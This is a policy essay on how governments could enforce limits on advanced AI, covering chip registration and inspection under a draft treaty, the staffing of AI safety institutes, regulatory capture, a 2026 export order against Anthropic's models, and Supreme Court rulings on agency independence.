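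The Montreal Protocol required all production of CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam, to end by 2010. In May 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012. Campaigners then found Chinese foam factories that admitted to using CFC-11. In 2019 researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and global emissions returned to about their earlier level in 2019.

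A few scientists used air samples to find what the official reports had missed, but they took about six years to detect the problem and another year to locate it. That delay was tolerable because a few years of cheating only slightly slows the ozone layer's recovery. Violations of a ban on superintelligence would have to be found sooner, and an AI training run releases no distinctive gas. Its main outward signs are electricity use and heat, which are common to many kinds of building.

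### Finding chips and watching them

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would need an organization much larger than the OPCW. Its limits on training depend on governments knowing where the chips are, so members would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and place it at a declared site. They would have to update their registers at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving any chips, and could scrap broken chips only under supervision.

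The difficulty depends on the size of the cluster.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach the banned level of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | When the draft's timetable expects governments to have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Satellites can spot a site with 10,000 chips from its size, its heat and the substation that supplies it. Inspectors could visit sites with a legitimate reason to use a lot of power, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody had converted them into data centres. But an H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100 of them use only 70 kilowatts, no more than many commercial buildings. To find clusters that small, governments would have to trace sales records, interview the engineers who install cooling systems, buy chips from smugglers in sting operations,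 and offer asylum to foreign whistleblowers.

Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. At the price they give, 100 H100s would cost about $3 million, and they could exceed the training limit in under four months. If smugglers have already taken 100,000 chips into China, those would be enough for 1,000 clusters of 100. The draft's treaty text gives governments 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100s, but under the draft's timetable, they would finish registering the smallest ones only in the second year.

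Enforcing a less strict limit would require a much smaller government. If governments banned only training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a violator with 10,000 H100s would need almost four months to reach that limit, and one with 1,000 would need more than three years. Inspectors could then concentrate on sites that satellites can see, but many more powerful models would be legal.

Governments would also have to monitor more computers over time. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, the smallest cluster worth monitoring would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, and to less than one chip after three. Without the draft's restrictions on research, governments might eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

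New chips are easier to track than old ones. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's own chip industry complicates this, but Scher and colleagues still think the existing supply chain would be fairly easy to monitor.

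Inspectors at the declared sites would have to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, and repeat some of the declared computations to check that the operator had described them honestly. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a model. If none of this convinced the inspectors, the chips would have to stay off. Devices built into the chips might eventually replace some of the inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect good ones to take two to five years to develop.

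Governments already supervise some industries this closely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at each American nuclear power plant, and a US slaughterhouse cannot operate without federal inspectors on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

The draft is weaker on undeclared sites. It allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country and requires access within 24 hours. But every inspection needs the agreement of the whole executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The two countries would therefore have to rely on their intelligence services to catch each other's violations, and the draft directs them to keep those services at work. Under the chemical convention, by contrast, an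 inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote against it within 12 hours.

### Policing research

Each country would also need an agency to enforce the draft's restrictions on AI research and penalise those who disobeyed. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and track where they worked.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The main chip companies employ about a million. If an official spent one day a year on each person, including preparation, and worked 200 days a year, covering the 5,000 would take 25 officials, the 70,000 would take 350, and the million would take 5,000. A staff of 25 or 350 is small by the standards of national governments. The harder problem is that an interviewer may not recognise a lie, and a few people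 with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI without attracting attention.

A government can give people less reason to break a rule, as well as penalizing those who do. From 1994, an international centre in Moscow paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, so that they would not sell their skills to other countries. A government that made the work of thousands of AI researchers illegal would have a similar reason to find them other work.

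A single country could start with much less. Belfield describes a gradual path in which companies first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and later let auditors check how they use their data centres. Under one proposal, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing else about the work. Belfield thinks the system would need to cover only five to ten very large companies. This depends on frontier training continuing to need enormous amounts of computation, and he says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if it did not.

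### The AI bodies that exist

The US government's main body for testing advanced AI is tiny. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), its British counterpart gets about eight times its $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts British funding at almost six times the US figure, because it adds to the US figure half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years.

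| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of the British institute's | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | More than 125 in 2025, many of them not working on frontier models |
| Money | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with the loan | About £66 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Power over developers | None, so companies cooperate voluntarily | None, so companies cooperate voluntarily | Can demand information and test models, and the Commission can fine companies or restrict a model's sale |

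The American centre could not police a universal rule, and it struggles to do the job it already has. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the centre would need $26 million a year to do a minimal version of its assigned work and $84 million to do all of it. The larger sum is close to the budget of the OPCW. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so the centre could employ only about 43 even if it spent its entire $15 million on them. If the United States devoted the same share of government spending to this work as Britain does, it would spend $850 million.

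That small staff spends some of its time on other work. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, lists among its tasks protecting American technology from burdensome regulation abroad.

The lack of capacity showed when Anthropic released Claude Mythos in 2026. Weeks later, IFP says, the agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still had no access to the model. Transformer reports that the centre tested Mythos shortly before the government restricted it, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. The British institute also lacks regulatory powers, but it has closer ties to the rest of its government. Anthropic and OpenAI credited it with finding several weaknesses in their new models, and the American centre with none.

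The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor resigned in July after three months, and that the head of NIST took over temporarily. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. By then the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations, a change that the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) had questioned in June. State regulators and outside researchers can't build on evaluations they can't read, which makes the centre's small staff less useful.

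Both parties have shown some interest in enlarging the centre. In January 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a congressional hearing that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The president requested $27 million for it in his 2027 budget. In June a House committee approved a bill that would make the centre permanent in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But House budget rules capped the amount in the bill at $20 million, less than IFP's estimate for even the minimal version.

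State governments have even less capacity. The California office that receives incident reports deals mainly with wildfires, floods and earthquakes, and New York is still setting up its AI office. Winter and Bullock think that states generally can't handle sensitive technical reports securely, and that only the federal government can realistically develop the capacity to do so. Illinois will rely on private auditors from 2028, but Winter and Bullock argue that private oversight still requires capable officials to decide which auditors are competent and dismiss those that aren't.

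### Why money alone may not be enough

Governments find it hard to hire people who understand frontier AI. The top of the ordinary US federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, and Winter and Bullock say that private companies sometimes offer orders of magnitude more. The EU faces further difficulties, including slow recruitment and political pressure to hire from all its member countries. In Britain, both Conservative and Labour governments have treated hiring researchers from leading AI companies as a measure of success for the country's AI institute. Winter and Bullock also suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency. That would help in a crisis, but routine inspections need permanent staff.

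Cuts have made the problem worse in the United States, where the federal civilian workforce shrank by roughly a tenth in 2025. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an Agriculture Department official said in October 2026 that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a person checking the department's own use of AI. Congress has resisted some of the proposed cuts. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) cites a report that lawmakers increased NIST's funding after the administration proposed cutting it.

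Procedure can use up whatever capacity is left. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, describes a federal computer security law that offers a menu of about 300 safeguards, from which government engineers should choose the ones that suit their system. In practice, managers who don't understand the system have to approve it, and none of them wants to be blamed for leaving something out. Engineers therefore have to implement all 300, which can add months or years to a project and leaves less time to test whether the system is secure.

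Hiring suffers in the same way. In 2017 a Pentagon technology team held a contest to find flaws in its software. Jack Cable beat 600 other security researchers, and the team encouraged him to apply for a job. A personnel officer who did not recognise the programming tools on his CV rejected him and advised him to spend a few years selling computers at Best Buy. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials intervened. Pahlka blames the way agencies apply laws against favouritism. They let only personnel staff judge early applications, although the law does not require this. When agencies tried letting specialists assess other specialists, they hired better people.

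Pahlka's evidence is mostly individual cases, and a government with fewer procedures might make other bad decisions, including corrupt ones. But the cases are directly relevant to whether a clear rule needs little government. Pahlka describes an official who had heard that AI was risky and told health researchers not to use "algorithms", a word that covers almost any calculation. A precise legal limit would leave less room for that kind of error, but it would not help an inspectorate hire someone like Cable, who might notice that a declared data centre was doing something it shouldn't.

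## Who checks the power that each approach creates

A government strong enough to shut down a dangerous company can also mistreat a harmless one. *The New Comparative Economics* (2003), by Simeon Djankov and four other economists, divides a society's losses into "disorder", harm that private people do to one another, and "dictatorship", harm that a government and its officials do to the people they rule. Stronger public control reduces disorder but makes dictatorship worse, and the best arrangement has the smallest total loss.

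The economists ranked four arrangements from least to most public control. In the first, only competition and reputation restrain companies. The second relies on courts, where a judge acts only when somebody sues. Judges have no programme of their own to carry out, but a rich company can outspend its victims. In the third, regulators can look for violations themselves and become experts in one industry, but politicians can also turn them against opponents. In the fourth, the state owns the industry, so nobody outside the government has much power to resist it.

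These invented figures show how the comparison works.

| Arrangement | Loss from private harm | Loss from abuse by the state | Total | Total if private harm is five times worse | Total if the state is twice as abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition and reputation | 100 | 5 | 105 | 505 | 110 |
| Courts | 60 | 15 | 75 | 315 | 90 |
| Regulator | 30 | 35 | 65 | 185 | 100 |
| State ownership | 20 | 80 | 100 | 180 | 180 |

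A regulator does best with the original figures, but state ownership does slightly better if the technology is five times as dangerous, and courts do better if the government is twice as abusive. So two people can agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about creating an agency, because one of them, like Buterin, is more afraid of concentrated power.

This ranking depends on who enforces a law rather than how specific the law is, so a universal rule has no fixed place in it. If only injured people could enforce a ban on large training runs, by suing, the ban would rank with the courts. If inspectors enforced it, the ban would rank with the regulators, and the inspectors could abuse their access to companies even though they had no say over the limit.

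In 2002, Djankov and other economists found some evidence that licensing encourages abuse. They compared the number of official steps needed to start a business in 85 countries, which ranged from 2 in Canada to 21 in the Dominican Republic. Countries that required more steps had more corruption, but not better goods. The study doesn't prove that permits cause corruption, since corrupt officials may invent permits to collect bribes. A permit to open a shop also prevents much less harm than a good AI licence might.

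The ranking assumes that more control reduces private harm. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned this in a discussion of *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024). He thought strict regulation might cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments proved worse than companies at making AI safe. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, described his most ambitious proposal, a single United Nations project in which many countries would vote on each major training run. That would be close to state ownership, and if Ngo is right about governments, it could increase both kinds of loss.

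### How companies bend agencies and legislatures

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He attributed this to incentives. If a regulation costs each of 100 million consumers $1 and gives each of five companies $20 million, hardly any consumer will bother to object, but every company has good reason to lobby. Stigler thought established companies especially want governments to keep out competitors. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then controlled American air routes, had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

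People often cite Stigler as a critic of agencies, but some of his evidence concerned numerical limits in state law. In the 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station. If it served two or more, and so competed with the railway, it could carry only 7,000. Although any inspector with a weighbridge could check compliance with this bright-line rule, it protected the railways.

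Lawmakers can favour an industry even with a universal rule. In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency limited the sulphur dioxide that new coal-fired power stations could emit. Stations could comply by burning low-sulphur coal from the western states. In 1977 Congress required new stations to also remove a percentage of the sulphur, however clean their coal was. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that this protected eastern mines, whose high-sulphur coal would otherwise have lost customers.

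Kokotajlo still expects a pause to be harder to capture than more complicated rules. He worries that a system of tests and safety measures would become a "selective pause" that spared the largest companies. His worry is plausible because every definition and exception gives lobbyists something to change. But even a one-line ban has to include a number, which companies can lobby to change.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss thought scholars had become too quick to allege capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), they argued that anyone alleging it should explain what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this and did enough to cause it. They also distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation,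 from weak capture, which only makes regulation less useful. Abolishing the agency is a sensible remedy for strong capture but would make matters worse if the capture is weak.

Few accusations about AI law meet this standard. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Mistral, a French developer, had lobbied against such duties, and one of its advisers was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. The final Act kept the duties but exempted open models from some of them unless the models posed systemic risk. The exemption helped Mistral, which published many of its models, but also universities and small companies that build on open models, so it is hard to show that it went against the public interest.

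California's $500 million revenue threshold is similarly ambiguous. Legislators may have chosen it to spare small businesses, but revenue is a poor proxy for danger. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without selling a product. Such a company could train a very dangerous model and still be exempt from most of the law.

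David Sacks's charge that Amodei's plan for federal AI duties is "regulatory capture" also lacks some of this evidence. Sacks would have to show that the public interest required a weaker plan.

### Whether the law binds the government

The most important exemptions are often for the government itself. The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company builds or operates them. The legal reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. If an army uses a chatbot that is also sold to offices, the Act still covers the civilian product.

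The AI treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024 has a similar gap. It excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. These exclusions make much less sense for preventing catastrophes than for laws about privacy or discrimination, where they make some sense because armies raise special problems. A system that escapes from a military laboratory is no safer than one that escapes from a company. The exclusions also undermine the argument that equal treatment lets rival states trust one another.

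Legislatures can bind the government if they say so clearly. In April 1992 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not fine the US Department of Energy for past violations of waste and water-pollution laws at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly allowed such fines. Within six months Congress amended the hazardous-waste law to allow them at military bases as well as nuclear weapons plants.

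Secrecy also makes oversight harder because outsiders cannot tell whether a classified programme is obeying the law. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose letting governments classify the details of a decision to use advanced AI, but not the existence of a record of that decision. They point out that legislatures could make this a condition of funding. A legislator could then at least ask who had approved a secret system and whether anybody had objected.

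### The order to Anthropic and Khanna's agency

A US government decision in June 2026 showed how much power officials already had over AI companies. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for testing before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing system. Anthropic then released Fable 5, its first public model of the Mythos class, and officials discovered that users could bypass its safeguards. On 12 June, days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States.

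Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. It called the order "disproportionate" and warned that the same approach could stop every leading company from releasing new models, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026).

The legal basis for the order was weak. Commerce used a confidential letter that tells one company it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a few named countries, including Russia and China, but applied its order to foreigners from everywhere. The letter identified no such use. It was also doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counted as exporting the model, because the user never receives the model's weights. Existing rules generally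 treat cloud computing as a service outside export controls, and the mere possibility of gaining access to a technology does not count as releasing it. These rules weaken an argument Commerce could make, that a rival might ask a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers.

On 13 June David Sacks posted his account of the dispute. He had stepped down as White House AI adviser in March, as RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) reports, but he remained influential. The next day Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, proposed an independent AI safety agency so that the public could trust that such decisions were not politically motivated. Judging by the dates, the Commerce order almost certainly prompted the exchange between Khanna and Sacks.

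Khanna's point was more persuasive because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" during their dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Officials may have had good security reasons for the June order, since Anthropic itself had warned about what Mythos could do to computer systems. But outsiders could not tell whether the government was responding to a dangerous model or punishing a company it disliked.

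The order ended through negotiation. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic never challenged the order in court (HSF Kramer, 2026), though another company sued on 23 June. The government kept a leading model from the public for 18 days without a judge ruling on whether it had the power to do so.

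In a September post, Khanna (2026) expanded his plan, calling for a federal agency like those that regulate nuclear power and aircraft, certification of AI systems before release, compulsory insurance, and criminal penalties for releasing an uncertified model. He also wanted systems to have kill switches and to need human permission before rewriting themselves. That month Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

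### The end of most independent agencies

Fifteen days after Khanna first proposed his agency, the Supreme Court ruled out the usual way of making such an agency independent. In March 2025 President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court had upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), reasoning that the FTC did not exercise executive power.

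On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who exercise it. He found that the FTC exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. An agency that licensed AI developers and punished violations would probably do all three.

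The majority considers presidential control a form of accountability, not merely a way for presidents to get what they want. Roberts argued that when one elected person is responsible for the executive branch, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also argued that independent agencies do not escape politics, because officials who do not depend on the president tend to depend more on Congress.

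This argument has some force for AI. If an independent commission licensed a model that later caused a disaster, voters could not remove the commissioners. But elections are a crude check on a single licensing decision, because voters judge a president on many issues at once and only every four years. A president in a second term cannot run again. The public would also struggle to hold anybody responsible for an order as secret as the one to Anthropic.

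Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the dissent, which Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined. She argued that the Constitution does not mention a general power of dismissal, that the founders disagreed about it, and that Congress had relied on independent agencies since 1887. She complained that the majority had not explained how far its ruling reached, and predicted that "chaos will follow". Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, raised the related concern that Congress had given these agencies broad powers to make rules and decide cases because it believed presidents could not control them, and presidents now could.

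On the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. President Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the Court voted five to four to let her stay while her case continued. It held that the president needs a substantial reason to dismiss a governor, and must first describe the evidence to the governor and consider a reply. Roberts justified the exception by comparing the Federal Reserve with two national banks that Congress created in 1791 and 1816, which were largely free of presidential control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two decisions. An AI agency would probably struggle to claim the same exception, because the founders created no similar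 agency.

### What independence an AI agency could still have

Congress could still make an AI agency harder for a president to control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests several ways, such as requiring Senate approval of the agency's leaders, a minimum number of members for any decision, or more than a bare majority of votes. If an AI commission had five members, no more than three from one party, and needed four votes to act, the president's party could not act without persuading at least one member from outside the party.

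But the president could dismiss the other two members and leave their seats empty, as Trump did at the FTC, and the commission would then be unable to act. If companies needed its licence to train a model, all new training would stop. If they could train freely until it ordered them to stop, the safeguard would be gone. Congress would therefore have to decide what happens when the commission cannot act. People who fear a catastrophe would want training to halt by default, but that would let a president stop all new training by dismissing two members.

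Another option is to separate the power to investigate from the power to give orders. Roberts noted that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and cited an earlier case that distinguished gathering information from enforcing the law in court. Congress might be able to protect a body that only tested models and reported the results. The GAO, Congress's auditor, already works roughly this way, and the president cannot dismiss its head. Such a body could have told the public whether Fable 5 was as dangerous as Commerce believed, but it could not have overruled the order.

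The existing agencies that could serve as models have little protection from presidential control. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the same kind of protection against removal as Slaughter, and the head of the Federal Aviation Administration works within a department that the president controls. The Department of Artificial Intelligence in the Sanders-Casar bill would presumably answer to the president as other departments do.

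An agency's staff might matter more than its leaders, since staff would know if a political appointee was ignoring a dangerous test result. Bednar (2026), in *Slaughter's Silence*, thinks the ruling is best read as covering only an agency's top officials, but notes that the majority never said so. He worries that the uncertainty will make experts leave or keep quiet. In a recent survey, 22.5 per cent of federal employees were confident that they could report a suspected violation without retaliation, compared with 72 per cent on a similar question in 2024. Bednar blames the fall mainly on the administration's wider treatment of the civil service, which began long before the ruling.

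### Judges, juries and prosecutors

Two Supreme Court decisions from June 2024 moved other powers from agencies to the courts. One of them, *Loper Bright*, ended the courts' 40-year practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Fishing companies brought the case because they objected to a regulation that made them pay for government-approved observers on their boats.

Congress can still give an agency room for judgement if the law does so explicitly. The Sanders-Casar bill would ban systems with traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. If the bill did not say who should interpret those words, a judge would have the final say. If it told the new department to define them, the judge would mainly check that the department had stayed within its authority and given sensible reasons. An expert agency is therefore still possible under *Loper Bright*, but Congress has to decide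 more carefully what to leave to it.

In *Jarkesy*, the Securities and Exchange Commission had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of fraud, tried the case before its own judge, and fined him and his firm $300,000. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury. An AI agency that wanted to fine a developer for lying about safety tests would probably have to persuade a jury too, because the charge closely resembles ordinary fraud. It is less clear whether a fine for exceeding a limit on computation would require a jury, because the Court did not overrule a 1977 decision that let a workplace safety agency fine employers without one.

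Jury trials protect companies from an agency that acts as prosecutor and judge, but they are slow and require jurors to follow technical evidence. The decision concerned penalties, so it does not obviously prevent an agency from refusing a licence. If fines become hard to collect, an agency will have more reason to rely on licences, which give officials more power over a company than fines do.

A universal rule does not avoid these problems, because the executive branch normally also enforces statutes. In 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese owner of TikTok, a video app, to sell it or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025. Three days later President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he repeatedly extended that instruction while his administration arranged a sale. The law named TikTok and set a deadline, which left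 little doubt about what it required. A president could decline to enforce a ban on large training runs against a favoured company.

Congress could let other people sue to enforce an AI ban, as it did with the deadlines for limits on toxic air pollutants. But federal courts hear suits only from people who can show a specific injury, a requirement that defeated the steelworkers' union in the asbestos case. Somebody who feared a future catastrophe might have even more trouble showing an injury.

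### Supervisors that do not act

An agency can also fail by never using its strongest powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, and the bank Credit Suisse. According to FINMA's own review, it inspected the bank 108 times between 2018 and 2022 and found 382 problems that needed action, 113 of them high or critical risks. It issued warnings and brought enforcement cases, but never took its most drastic measures. In March 2023 the government had to arrange a rescue over a weekend. FINMA later said it needed stronger powers, including the power to fine banks.

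Independence does not remove this reluctance. Silicon Valley Bank, in California, failed in the same month with 31 unresolved warnings from the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. The Federal Reserve had the legal authority to do more, and its governors already had the protection from dismissal that the Court would uphold in *Cook*.

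Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to first publish who can stop a project, who can overrule that person, and whether anyone has used or tested the power to stop it. A company could do this without waiting for its rivals. A contract would then place a supervisor inside the company, financed by a common fund and authorized to halt certain training runs and releases. Eventually a law would make the arrangement compulsory, because a company could otherwise withdraw from the contract just when the supervisor tried to stop something valuable.

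The proposal also includes rules to restrain the supervisor. These would specify what evidence justifies a stop, and only a separate, independent body could extend an emergency stop beyond a short period. Companies would have a right to a fast appeal. The public record would name anyone who overruled a warning and give their reasons. The supervisor would also have to record its decisions not to act, and others would review them. This last rule responds to the failure at Credit Suisse, because there is usually nobody to blame when a warning leads to no action.

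The order to Anthropic shows why a government would need similar limits.

| Proposed safeguard | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stated evidence for a stop | The Commerce letter named no military-intelligence use of the models |
| Publication | The letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it four days later |
| A time limit that only an independent body can extend | Commerce itself decided when to lift the controls |
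| A fast appeal | Anthropic negotiated with the officials who had issued the order |

Appeals can also release dangerous models, though. Suppose a supervisor stops 90 of every 100 dangerous models and 10 of every 100 harmless ones. An equally accurate appeals body then reviews each stop. It releases 9 of the 10 harmless models, but also 9 of the 90 dangerous ones. If there are 100 harmless models for every dangerous one, the appeals free 100 harmless models for each dangerous model they let through. That is worthwhile for most products, but not if releasing a dangerous model does 1,000 times as much harm as stopping a harmless one. An AI law could reduce this risk by keeping the stop in place unless the developer proved that the supervisor was wrong.

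Publishing names can also make decisions worse. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. An AI supervisor who expected blame for every disaster might refuse every application, while one who expected blame for every delay might refuse none. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge officials by whether they considered the evidence and answered objections, rather than by the outcome. This is fairer, but it requires reviewers who understand the evidence, and many people with that knowledge have worked for the companies or hope to.
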